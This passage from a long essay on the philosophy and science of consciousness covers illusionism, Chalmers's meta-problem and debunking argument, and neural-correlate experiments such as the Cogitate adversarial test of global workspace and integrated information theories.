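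Veit's better point is about intrinsic natures. If scientists fail to explain experience because they describe only structure, then they have also failed to explain water, lightning and everything else. If they have explained those things, describing structure must sometimes be enough to explain what something is. Goff can reply that nobody is acquainted with a quality of water that chemists leave out, whereas anyone who has seen red is acquainted with a quality that the blind neuroscientist doesn't know. This reply supports the claim that science leaves out something about experience. It doesn't show that science leaves out something about electrons, which panpsychists need to show and Veit can deny.

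Physicalists can also accept that the sighted person gains something from introspection while denying that it reveals the whole nature of the experience. Goff thinks it does reveal what it is to feel a certain way, partly because people can tell just by reflecting that the experience of red is like the experience of orange. But panpsychism becomes harder to defend the more introspection reveals. Roelofs (2020) calls one part of this difficulty the revelation problem. If panpsychism were true and people knew the full nature of their pains, they should be able to tell that each pain consists of countless simpler experiences, but nobody can. Panpsychists may reply that introspection misses these simpler experiences, but physicalists can then give the same explanation for why it doesn't reveal neurons.

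## Illusionism and the explanation of our beliefs about experience

Panpsychists and physicalists can agree that introspection leaves a lot out. Illusionists think it also leads people to believe, wrongly, that their experiences have felt qualities. Dennett was the most prominent defender of this idea. His 1988 case against qualia includes the example of a beer drinker who cannot tell whether the taste has changed or only the reaction to it.

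Dennett develops the point with two fictional coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn. Both loved their company's coffee six years ago and now dislike it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his sense of taste, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did. Either could be mistaken. The taste might have changed gradually without Chase noticing, and Sanborn might misremember how good the coffee used to be.

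Tests would help a little. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he sipped a few minutes ago, nobody should trust his comparison across six years. But his behaviour always reflects the taste and his reaction together, and Dennett argues that physiologists couldn't fully separate them either. Suppose surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and he slowly adapts until he talks and behaves as he did before. Physiologists then find that he adapted through a change in how his brain compares new tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still taste salty to him, with his memories changed to match, or the comparison may happen before the taste arises, so that sugar tastes sweet again. Both explanations fit the physiological facts and everything Chase notices.

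Some real patients are just as hard to describe. One could sort colours without error but couldn't match them to their names, and was unaware of any problem. Another complained that everything looked black or grey, yet when told to guess, he named dull colours correctly about half the time. Dennett found that some philosophers had strong but conflicting opinions about what had happened to such patients' qualia.

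A natural reply is that Chase at least knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett asks what the point is of claiming this knowledge if it doesn't help Chase decide whether the taste has changed. But if Chase has this knowledge, he knows that the coffee tastes of something, and that is enough to raise the question of why it does. The case of the coffee tasters shows that people know much less about changes in their qualia than they suppose. To show that there are no qualia at all, an illusionist also has to explain how people could be wrong about their present experience.

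### What illusionists deny

Frankish compares qualia with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to include psychic forces, look for a known force that explains it, or assume it is a trick and investigate how it works. Frankish thinks dualists treat qualia in the first way, most physicalists in the second, and illusionists in the third.

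Frankish's illusionism is the claim that experiences have no qualitative properties, physical or non-physical. Many physicalists hold a weaker view, that the feel of a pain is real but is not private, intrinsic or impossible to describe. When someone sees a tomato, according to Frankish, introspection misrepresents a physical property as a simple reddish feel. He calls this property "quasi-phenomenal redness". It is not qualitative, so explaining it is an ordinary scientific problem.

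Illusionists accept the existence of sensory states, people's awareness of them, and all their effects on thought, emotion and action. *Are Feels Real?* quotes Frankish as saying that people certainly have conscious experiences, including pain and pleasure, and that illusionists deny only a theory of what these experiences are. He expects people to go on talking about how things feel. Similarly, someone who has just seen *King Lear* may say that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. The remark has a point even though there was no anguish on the stage, and it isn't really about the actor's gestures.

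Whether illusionists deny qualia in the neutral sense therefore depends on what the phrase "what it is like" means. Frankish accepts that an experience is like something for a creature if this means only that the creature represents the experience to itself, which zombies would also do. He grants that people are zombies in the technical sense, but denies that this would leave them with no inner life. He thinks that anyone who understood a zombie's sensory states, their effects and the zombie's access to them couldn't clearly imagine the zombie without an inner life.

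Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, objects that illusionists usually inflate the idea of consciousness before rejecting it. They assume that consciousness would have to have some dubious property, such as being impossible to doubt or to reduce to anything else, and then argue that nothing has that property. Frankish replies by challenging physicalists who believe in qualia to say what is left, beyond a quasi-phenomenal property, once they have removed privacy, intrinsicness and the rest. The challenge is fair, but Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by pointing to examples, which a person can do without a theory of what the examples share.

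### Why people find experience puzzling

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) treats the illusion problem as part of a more general problem that every view faces. This meta-problem is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. People say, for instance, that they can't see how pain could be physical, or that someone else's green might look like their own red. Saying such things is behaviour, so explaining it is one of the easy problems.

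Chalmers asks for an explanation of our beliefs about experience that doesn't mention consciousness or qualia. People may find experience puzzling because they notice that it really is puzzling, but that explanation would bring back the hard problem. The requirement leaves open whether experience has effects. An interactionist who believes that consciousness collapses wave functions could describe something that collapses them in certain circumstances, and trace its effects as far as the person's speech, without calling it consciousness.

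### A simplified model of attention

One proposed explanation is the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. In *A Conceptual Framework for Consciousness*, he asks how a machine that processes information could come to insist that it is conscious.

When someone looks at a cup on a crowded desk, signals about many objects compete in the brain, and the brain strengthens those about the cup at the expense of the others. This physical process is attention. To control a process well, a brain needs a model of it. For example, it controls an arm using a model of the arm's shape and position, which contains nothing about individual muscle fibres. Graziano proposes that the brain also has a model of its own attention, called the attention schema.

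This model is also simplified. It leaves out neurons and competing signals because the brain doesn't need those details to direct its attention. It represents attention as a power inside the person that takes hold of the cup.

According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Graziano's non-mystical approach to consciousness* (2022), one of Graziano's basic principles is that people can believe something and talk about it only if their brain contains it as information. When someone asks the person about the cup, the information available about attention is the simplified model, so the person claims to have an inner awareness of the cup. Closer to Truth's *Graziano's Attention Schema Theory* says the brain reports a "ghostly, non-physical essence". Introspection can't correct this because it draws on the same model. *The Attention Schema Theory* claims that a machine built along these lines would "believe"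 that it is conscious in the same sense as people do.

The weak point is the move from a model that omits physical details to one that describes awareness as non-physical. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher David Armstrong. In a stage illusion, a cloth hides a woman's head, and she seems not to have one. But when another person blocks the view of someone's head, people don't usually get that impression. Similarly, someone may have no idea how their computer works without thinking that it works by non-physical means. Brains presumably also have simplified models of their own beliefs, yet the belief that Paris is in France doesn't strike people as mysterious in the way pain does.

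Chalmers also suggests that the visual system, which has no information about the physics of surfaces, may mark similarities between objects by representing them as sharing simple qualities, which people call colours. A model of the mind might then represent the person as standing in a simple relation of awareness to these qualities, although both the relation and the qualities are really very complex. Experience would then seem simple, unlike the brain. Chalmers thinks people also have a sense of direct acquaintance with their experiences, which they don't have with their beliefs, and this sense needs explaining too.

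Even with these additions, the theory has to explain why people resist illusionism so strongly. They can usually accept that objects don't have colours in quite the way they seem to, but not that nobody feels pain. Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* quotes a proposal by Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson about why people are so certain that they have such experiences. They think the brain interprets its sensory signals in several stages, and may come to represent some conclusions from the middle stages as especially certain.

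The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, whose work Frankish discusses, argues that creatures that seem to themselves to have a magical inner life take more interest in their own existence and engage more deeply with the world. If so, natural selection could have favoured the illusion. All these explanations are still incomplete, but together they make it plausible that scientists could one day explain what people say about qualia without appealing to qualia.

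### The debunking argument

Chalmers sets out how an illusionist could use such an explanation. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Our beliefs about qualia have a correct explanation that is independent of qualia.
2. If our beliefs about qualia have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about qualia are not justified.

People make similar arguments about gods. If psychologists and historians can fully explain why people believe in a god, and people would have believed in it whether or not it existed, then their belief is not evidence that the god exists. The conclusion about qualia is only that belief in them is unjustified, not that the belief is false, but someone who accepts this has little reason to go on believing in them.

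Nobody has a complete explanation of our claims about experience yet, but anyone who accepts causal closure should expect one to exist, because speaking and writing are physical events. This is a serious problem for dualists who accept closure. Chalmers's zombie twin has no qualia, but its brain is exactly like his, so it also writes papers on the hard problem and insists that it feels pain. Physical processes in its brain fully explain this behavior, and what it writes about itself is false. The same processes take place in Chalmers. If qualia have no physical effects, these processes also fully explain what he writes, and his papers are true only because he happens to have qualia as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, said in 2008 that on this view the papers are right "by a separate and additional miracle".

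Illusionists don't have to explain how our beliefs about qualia could be true, since they think that Chalmers and his zombie twin are alike and that both are wrong to believe they have qualia. Chalmers rejects that conclusion but takes the problem seriously, and he formulates a second argument that doesn't rely on justification. If the explanation of what people are disposed to say about qualia is independent of qualia, they could be right only by coincidence, which is hard to believe.

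### Direct acquaintance

Chalmers answers the debunking argument with the same defence he gives epiphenomenalists. He argues that direct acquaintance with a pain justifies the belief in it, whatever caused the belief, and that the pain is itself part of the belief. On this view, the twin has no pain and so doesn't share the person's belief, even though it says the same words.

Frankish answers with another imaginary creature, a "representational zombie". It has a full range of qualia, but its brain contains no representations of them, so it couldn't think about them, remember them, report them or care about them. People need mental representations to do any of these things, and the processes that produce representations can go wrong. Frankish concludes that acquaintance may provide certainty, but that people could never express this certainty to others or even use it in their own thinking.

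This objection shows that acquaintance can't explain what people say, but not that it can't justify what they believe, unless justification has to depend on causes or representations, which Chalmers denies. But this reply still doesn't explain why people are disposed to say true things about qualia, so the coincidence remains. Frankish (2019) adds that a realist who relies on more than the intuitions that science has explained away will probably have to accept either substance dualism or a mysterious kind of subjectivity that things have by their nature. Many dualists would accept something of the kind, but it would be a large concession for a physicalist.

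### What a physical explanation may already include

Beliefs about tables show a different weakness in the debunking argument. A neuroscientist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing only their brain, and a physicist could explain it by describing only particles. Neither explanation mentions tables, but the belief is still justified, because the table caused the brain activity and consists of some of the particles. As Chalmers points out, explaining a belief without mentioning its object is not enough to debunk it. To debunk belief in qualia, the explanation must also be independent of them, meaning that qualia neither cause nor make up anything it describes.

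Physicalists who believe in qualia can deny that the explanation is independent in this stronger sense. If pain is a brain process that helps to cause people's statements about pain, then a neuroscientist who describes this process is describing the pain. People who say they are in pain aren't right by luck, because the process could not have occurred without the pain. Papineau, replying to Chalmers, agrees that explaining people's intuitions is the key to understanding consciousness, but thinks that ordinary physicalism already provides a natural answer. An illusionist will object that people believe in simple felt qualities, and nothing in the brain fits that description. But people had true beliefs about lightning long before they knew what it was. So the debunking argument gives physicalists a reason to think that introspection is wrong about the nature of pain, but no reason to deny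 that pain exists.

Russellian monists and interactionists can similarly reply that experience carries out some of the processes that the explanation describes, as neurons carry out the computations in a computational account of behaviour. Chalmers finds this reply the most promising for realists, including physicalists. But if something other than experience could have carried out the same processes, people would have said the same things without experience, and it still seems lucky that they are right. If, as Mørch claims, only experience could have certain causal powers, it would not be luck.

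The debunking argument is therefore strongest against epiphenomenalism and weakest against the view that qualia are physical. It can't establish illusionism by itself, because several views are compatible with a complete explanation of what people say about experience. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main views can explain in its own way why people find consciousness puzzling, and that nobody can choose between these explanations without already assuming one of the views. That seems right about the final choice, though research could still rule out particular mechanisms, such as Graziano's.

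### Whether an illusion of pain would hurt

Many people think illusionism contradicts itself. They argue that a stick in water can look bent without being bent, but that if someone seems to themselves to be in pain, it is because they hurt. Searle wrote that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish replies that "seeming to be in pain" can mean two things. It can mean having an experience that feels like pain, and in that sense whoever seems to be in pain is in pain. But illusionists mean that the brain represents itself as having a painful feeling, and a representation doesn't need to have the property it represents. A less controversial example is that people tend to think they see their whole surroundings in detail, when they see detail only in a small area. They can make this mistake just by judging that they have a detailed experience of the edges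 of the scene, without having one.

Chalmers accepts this reply. He thinks illusionism is coherent but false, and gives a very short argument:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. Therefore illusionism is false.

Frankish can deny the second premise, that no one feels pain if illusionism is true, if feeling pain means being in a certain functional state. Chalmers answers that this isn't what people mean when they find it obvious that they feel pain. An illusionist who instead denies the first premise, that people feel pain, can point out that illusionism predicts that people will find this premise obvious. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence against illusionism is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious that they do. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that defenders of the argument can't show that its first premise has the kind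 of support they need.

It is hard to see how either side could persuade the other here. The argument gives most people a good reason to believe in pain, because they are more confident that they feel pain than of any premise in the case for illusionism. But that confidence counts for less if scientists can fully explain it without mentioning any felt quality, and if being in pain turns out not to be one of the things their explanation describes. Chalmers himself says that neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge of absurdity.

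The dispute also matters for ethics and science. Frankish (2024) discusses critics who think that illusionists deny what gives consciousness its moral value, and he accepts that this should make illusionists hesitate. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that qualia must be an illusion if physicalism is true, but fears that this would undermine the evidence from which people arrived at their physical picture of the world. An illusionist can reply that scientists need reliable senses and instruments but not felt qualities, since a zombie physicist could read a thermometer as accurately as anyone.

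### Whether "consciousness" names one thing

Realists and illusionists both assume that "consciousness" stands for a reasonably clear idea, and disagree about whether anything fits it. Bayne (2026), in *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, questions the idea itself. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature. Bayne thinks the concept of consciousness may instead group things that don't belong together, separate things that do, or both.

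Part of his evidence comes from other languages. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and pre-seventeenth-century English have no synonym for "consciousness" in the sense of there being something it is like to be in a state. The Mapudungun language of Chile has the word *rakizuam*, which covers some of what "consciousness" does but also includes awareness of depending on other people and on nature. Bayne admits that this settles nothing, since these languages had no word for quarks either. But it suggests that people can think about minds without giving consciousness a central place.

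If Bayne's suspicion is correct, a question such as whether bees are conscious may have no good answer, because the word "conscious" might cover several features of which bees have only some. It would also be a mistake to look for a single explanation of all experience. The original puzzle might remain, though. When chemists found that the word "jade" covers two different minerals, they still had to explain the chemical make-up of each. Chalmers is neutral about whether most people have a general concept of consciousness, and thinks the most common puzzles involve concepts of particular experiences, such as seeing red. Someone who stopped using the word "conscious" could still wonder why an injury hurts.

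## Brain experiments and theories of consciousness

Scientists can look for the brain activity that accompanies an experience without first deciding whether qualia are physical, non-physical or an illusion. According to *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025), Francis Crick and Christof Koch renewed this search in 1990, partly because new imaging methods could link brain activity with experience. The aim is to find the neural correlate of a particular experience, the smallest set of brain mechanisms sufficient for it. Seeing a face and seeing a house both require a working heart and an awake brain, so researchers treat these as background conditions and not as part of either correlate.

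### Holding the stimulus fixed

When someone looks at a face and then at a house, their experience changes, but so does the light entering their eyes, so any difference in brain activity might reflect only the light. Researchers can avoid this problem with binocular rivalry, in which they show a face to one eye and a house to the other. People see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes. The light alone can't explain brain activity that changes in step with these switches.

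Other experiments use a picture so faint that people notice it on only some trials, or hide a picture by quickly showing another after it. Researchers then compare trials on which people saw the picture with trials on which they didn't. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) call this the contrastive approach in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*.

In most of these experiments people say what they saw or press a button, so the comparison includes more than the experience. They may have been more attentive just before the trials on which they saw the picture. Afterwards they judge what they saw, remember it and prepare their response. A brain scan can't easily separate the correlate of the experience from the activity that leads up to it or follows it. This problem matters most for the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which is active in many studies of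 conscious vision but also helps people make decisions and plan actions.

### Experiments without reports

Frässle and colleagues tried to study binocular rivalry without relying on people's reports. They showed people's two eyes stripes moving in different directions. When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes drift along with it and then jump back, and in rivalry the drift follows whichever direction they see. After confirming this with ordinary reports, the team could infer what people saw from their eye movements alone. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, almost all the frontal activity related to switches in perception disappeared when people watched without reporting. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity came from introspection and action, not from the change in perception.

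In *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), Duman, Ehmann and colleagues suggest that the frontal activity may instead have faded because people with no task get bored, start to daydream and engage less with the stripes. In that case, their experience had changed too. Block, the critic of functionalism, has the opposite worry, which he calls the "bored monkey" problem. Someone with nothing else to do may start thinking about what they see, so removing the report doesn't remove all the activity that follows an experience. Both effects are plausible, and a scan of someone lying still doesn't show which occurred.

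In *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, Hesse and Tsao (2020) showed monkeys a face in one eye and a taco in the other. Each picture had a small cross that jumped from corner to corner, and the two crosses moved differently. The monkeys followed the cross on the picture they saw, so the experimenters could tell from their gaze which picture that was. Neurons in face-sensitive areas fired differently depending on what the monkey saw, but their firing changed even more when the experimenters physically switched the picture. These neurons therefore carried information about the picture the monkey was not seeing as well as the one it saw.

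Kapoor and colleagues (discussed by Duman and colleagues) found that the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys also changed with what the monkeys perceived, even when they did not report it. This weakens the conclusion that Frässle and colleagues drew from brain scans, because a scan averages over many neurons and can miss a pattern involving only a few.

Recordings from inside the human brain are more sensitive than scans. Surgeons implant electrodes in some patients with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, and researchers can use the same electrodes to study perception. Stockart and colleagues studied 29 such patients. The patients first pressed a button whenever they saw a faint face, and the team trained a computer program to detect from brain activity whether they had seen it. The patients later watched faces of two intensities without reporting anything,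 and the team assumed that they would see the more intense faces more often. The program could distinguish the two intensities using activity in the visual cortex, but not using parietal or frontal activity.

This result suggests the activity in the visual cortex was not a by-product of reporting. It doesn't show that this activity is the correlate of consciousness, because a more intense image would probably affect the visual cortex more whether or not the patient saw it. Stockart and colleagues, who reviewed 37 articles based on recordings of this kind, write that after about 30 years researchers still disagree about whether the correlates of consciousness include any prefrontal areas.

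### The workspace and integrated information

Two of the most prominent theories of consciousness also disagree about the front of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out both positions.

According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, in many separate circuits. When someone glances at a tomato, some of these circuits process its shape and colour. If their activity is strong enough, it triggers an "ignition" about a quarter of a second after the tomato appears. This is a sudden burst of activity across a network that links the prefrontal and parietal cortex with higher sensory areas. Information about the tomato then becomes available to many systems at once, such as those for memory and speech. In this theory,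 being conscious of the tomato is the same thing as this brain-wide broadcasting.

Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which Chalmers and McQueen used in their model of quantum collapse, start from experience instead. They list five properties that they think every experience has:

- It exists for its subject.
- It has structure.
- It is one specific way rather than another.
- It is unified.
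- It has definite borders.

They then look for physical systems with matching properties. To match the unity of experience, for example, the parts of a system must affect one another in a way that does not reduce to what they do separately. A number called phi measures how irreducible the system is. According to IIT, an experience is the whole structure of causes and effects within such a system. The structure's form determines what the experience is like, and phi determines how much experience there is. IIT's proponents expect phi to be highest towards the back of the cortex, where neurons connect in dense grids.

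Both theories therefore claim more than a correlation, but neither closes the epistemic gap by itself. Proponents of GNWT, like other functionalists, still have to explain why broadcasting should feel like anything. IIT's proponents start from experience, so they do not leave it out, but they have to assume that each property of experience has the physical counterpart they assign to it.

### The Cogitate study

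Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report Cogitate, a direct test of the two theories, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Leading proponents of both, including Stanislas Dehaene for GNWT and Giulio Tononi for IIT, agreed in advance with neutral researchers on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. Such tests had been rare. In a review cited by Cleeremans and colleagues, only 7% of earlier experiments on theories of consciousness tested more than one theory, and only 15% ended up challenging one.

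The study had 256 participants, and the researchers used three methods to record their brain activity:

- 120 people had functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and is good at showing where activity occurs but poor at showing when.
- 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields outside the head and is precise about timing but less so about location.
- 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the brain, which are precise about both but cover only the areas their doctors needed to examine.

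The team excluded some participants and used a third of the remaining fMRI and MEG data to refine its methods. The main results come from 73 people in the fMRI group, 65 in the MEG group and about 30 patients.

Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each category had 20 examples, shown facing forwards, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that example, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task. The direction a picture faced never mattered. The researchers could therefore study experiences that participants had no reason to report. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people were also conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

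The researchers registered three pairs of predictions before they analysed the results:

| Question | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as in sensory areas | Mainly in the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity |
| When is the activity present? | In brief prefrontal bursts when a picture appears and when it disappears | In the back of the cortex for as long as the experience lasts |
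| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Those specialised areas and the early visual cortex, for as long as the experience lasts |

To locate the information, the team trained programs to identify from brain activity what kind of picture someone was seeing. They trained each program on pictures that were irrelevant to the task and tested it on relevant ones, or the reverse, so that it couldn't succeed just by detecting the effects of the task. With data from electrodes implanted in the back of the cortex, the programs distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy (chance was 50%) for roughly as long as the picture was shown. In the prefrontal cortex, accuracy reached about 70%, but only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. With fMRI data, accuracy was about 75% for the back and 60% for the front.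 Both theories passed this part of the test.

The contrast was clearer when the programs had to identify which way a face was turned, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Using activity in the back of the cortex, they were right about 95% of the time with the electrodes, 75% with MEG and 45% with fMRI. Using prefrontal activity, they did no better than chance with the electrodes or fMRI. They reached 35% with MEG, but that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain. Participants could see which way each face was turned, so if the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast everything people are conscious of, it should have held this information. The electrode recordings also showed no prefrontal information about which face or object someone was seeing.

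GNWT did worse on timing. It predicted two bursts of prefrontal activity, one when a picture appeared and one when it disappeared. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed both bursts. The same analysis found both bursts in 10 electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second burst the most serious challenge to GNWT, because experience obviously changes when a blank screen replaces a picture.

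IIT narrowly passed the agreed timing test. Only 25 of 657 electrodes in the back of the cortex picked up activity that lasted as long as the picture. Information about which way a face was turned faded there after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen for another second.

IIT's most serious failed prediction was sustained, high-frequency synchrony between the early visual cortex and the areas specialised for faces and objects. The agreed measure showed only brief synchrony at low frequencies, mostly explained by the initial response to the picture. This matters because, according to IIT, the connections within a network help to determine what the experience is. IIT's proponents blame sparse coverage of the early visual cortex, where there were only 12 electrodes, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. That is a reasonable explanation for the electrode data, but the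 MEG recordings didn't support the prediction either.

GNWT also failed on the agreed measure of synchrony. Using a different measure that was not part of the main test, the team did find brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the specialised areas at about the predicted time.

The failed predictions in this study are more informative than the successful ones. Every picture was clearly visible, so brain activity that lasted as long as a picture might have tracked the picture rather than the experience of seeing it. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they were not identifying the correlate of consciousness, but they argue that the design can still show that a mechanism is unnecessary, because if it is absent during a clear experience, the experience can't depend on it.

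### Locations in the brain and mathematical cores

Ferrante and colleagues distinguish the core of each theory from its proposed location in the brain. The core of GNWT is a computational design in which a workspace broadcasts information to many systems, and the core of IIT is the mathematics of integrated information. Neither core is easy to test directly. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) notes critics' point that nobody can currently calculate phi for anything as complex as a human brain. Cogitate therefore tested the two sides' opposing claims about the prefrontal cortex and the back of the cortex. A proponent whose prediction failed could keep the core of the theory and revise the proposed location.

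In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls this a pity but a "necessary cost" of comparing such different theories. He adds that theorists can almost always find a reason why a single experiment didn't turn out as they expected.

Defenders of GNWT responded in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. They argue that the study confirmed a burst of activity after each picture appeared, whether or not the picture was relevant to the task. They also object that participants saw every picture, so the study couldn't test GNWT's central prediction, which concerns the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This objection is correct, and Melloni and colleagues had planned a second experiment that would distract people so that they missed some of the pictures. But the objection doesn't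 explain why the prefrontal cortex seemed to lack information about which way a face was turned when people were looking straight at it.

Other theories make some of the same predictions. Higher-order theories say that people are conscious of something only if they represent themselves as perceiving it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) points out that some of these theories, too, predict that the prefrontal cortex supplies what people see. Recurrent processing theory, which attributes consciousness to feedback within sensory areas, focuses on the back of the cortex, as integrated information theory (IIT) does. A result that favors the back of the cortex therefore doesn't specifically support IIT.

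### A bet and the experiments that followed

In 1998 Chalmers bet Koch a crate of wine that scientists would not have found the neural correlates of consciousness within 25 years. Koch, by then one of IIT's proponents in Cogitate, conceded at a conference in New York in 2023. The Cogitate team announced its first results at the same conference, and according to Nautilus, the announcement set off a public dispute about whether IIT is a scientific theory. Chalmers's win is not evidence for dualism, because dualists also expect experiences to have neural correlates, and Chalmers bet only that nobody would have found them by then.

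Gibbons and colleagues have since planned a similar test on macaques and mice. They will record individual neurons while the animals see or hear clear stimuli. They will also interfere with the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in macaques and light that silences neurons in mice. This would be an advance on Cogitate, because interfering with an area can show whether activity elsewhere depends on it. The protocol was published in February 2026 and contains no results.

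GNWT's predictions have changed since Cogitate. Its proponents now commit only weakly to a burst of activity at the end of a stimulus, because they think it should occur only if the animal notices the ending. In Cogitate, they expected the workspace to be inactive between bursts, but in the new protocol they expect it to actively maintain the information for as long as the animal is conscious of it. Revising a theory in response to evidence is legitimate, but these revisions also show how easily theorists can change a claim about the brain without changing the theory's core.

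The new test may also favor neither theory. GNWT passes the main causal test if interfering with the prefrontal cortex changes how accurately a program can identify the stimulus from parietal activity in macaques, and reduces that accuracy in mice. IIT passes if a program can still identify the stimulus from parietal or sensory activity at better than chance. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, both theories would pass. The researchers also have to assume that the animals are conscious of the stimuli, since the animals can't say whether they are.

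Another collaboration, Intrepid, compares IIT with two theories that describe the brain as predicting its sensory input. Corcoran et al. (2025) review all three theories. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes an Intrepid experiment on the part of each eye's view that falls where the retina has no receptors. IIT's proponents think that space feels extended because of how neurons are connected, so they predict that unusual connections should distort the space a person experiences, even where neurons are inactive. This experiment tests a more central claim of IIT than Cogitate did, because it concerns what an experience is like and not just where in the brain its correlate is.

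Some researchers think the field needs more than further tests of this kind. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, argue in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) that scientists have been wrong to assume that experience is a continuous stream. If so, researchers may have been mistaken to look for brain activity that sustains an experience for as long as a picture is shown. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, describes a paper in which the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that such theories have not been useful enough to justify the work put into them.

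### What a perfect correlate would provide

Even if researchers found a brain state that correlated perfectly with pain, the finding would not show whether that state causes the pain or is the pain. Some philosophers claim that no experiment could decide between these answers, but supporters of each would still use the discovery in their own way.

If experiments found the neural correlate of pain, physicalists could replace "C-fibres" with the name of a real brain state. Smart's appeal to simplicity would then favour identifying that state with pain over treating them as two things that always occur together. But if the correlate were a burst of activity that broadcasts information, functionalists would identify pain with the broadcasting, and identity theorists would identify it with that kind of neural activity. Studies of people can't show which view is right, because everyone with the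 correlate has both the neural activity and the broadcasting.

Finding the correlate of consciousness would give dualists the physical half of a psychophysical law. If all experiences depended on a single quantity, such as phi, the law might be as simple as those of physics, and Smart could no longer object that dualists need basic laws about billions of neurons. His objection would be stronger if each experience had its own complicated correlate. Interactionists would also learn where to look for the effects of experience on matter. But if ordinary physics and chemistry explained everything that happened in the correlate, they would lose the most promising place to find such effects.

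For panpsychists, a perfect correlate would help to show which arrangements of particles share a single experience. Goff's account of phenomenal bonding needs to specify those arrangements, and the correlate could rule out some candidates. For example, Gambini's proposal would be hard to defend if the correlate involved no quantum entanglement between neurons. But the correlate would not show that particles have experiences of their own. Researchers find correlates using reports, or behaviour they have checked against reports, and they cannot use either to find out whether an electron feels anything.

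## Why experiments struggle to decide between the answers

Even a perfect neural correlate of pain would leave open why the brain state and the pain always occur together. Kriegel, in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, sets out six possible explanations and matches each to a view about mind and matter:

| Why the brain state and the experience occur together | View that fits |
|---|---|
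| The brain state causes the experience | Most modern dualism |
| The experience causes the brain state | Some stronger forms of dualism |
| Something else causes both | Some quantum theories, and Leibniz's view that God arranged the match in advance |
| The brain state makes up the experience | Physicalism |
| The experience makes up the brain state | Idealism |
| Something else makes up both | Some forms of Russellian monism |

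Ordinary correlations also have different kinds of explanation. A match lights because someone strikes it. Tucson, Arizona, has very dry air, and it has the largest concentration of people with asthma in the United States because people with asthma move there. Shoplifting always goes with lawbreaking because shoplifting is lawbreaking. People can usually find out which explanation is right in such cases, but Kriegel suspects that no experiment could show which is right for pain.

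One possible test uses timing. A brain state that causes a pain should normally come before it, while a brain state that is the pain should be present at the same time, as water and its molecules are. But brain activity never stops, so a pain that begins at the same moment as brain state B also closely follows some earlier state A. A dualist can say that A caused the pain, and a physicalist can say that B is the pain. Researchers also have to rely on someone noticing the pain to time it, and noticing takes time. They could measure how long the brain takes to reach the state that goes with noticing. But noticing is itself conscious, so they would need to know whether that state causes the noticing or is the noticing, which is the original question.

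Another test looks for intermediate steps between brain states and experiences. Chemical reactions link the striking of a match to the flame it causes, but nothing links water to H2O, because they are the same thing. Finding no steps wouldn't rule out dualism, though, because dualists such as Chalmers think the laws connecting brains with experiences are basic and so don't expect any steps either. Kriegel can't think of a further test but allows that this may be a failure of imagination. The argument also doesn't cover dualists who think experience alters physical events, since some of their theories, such as collapse models, make predictions of their own.

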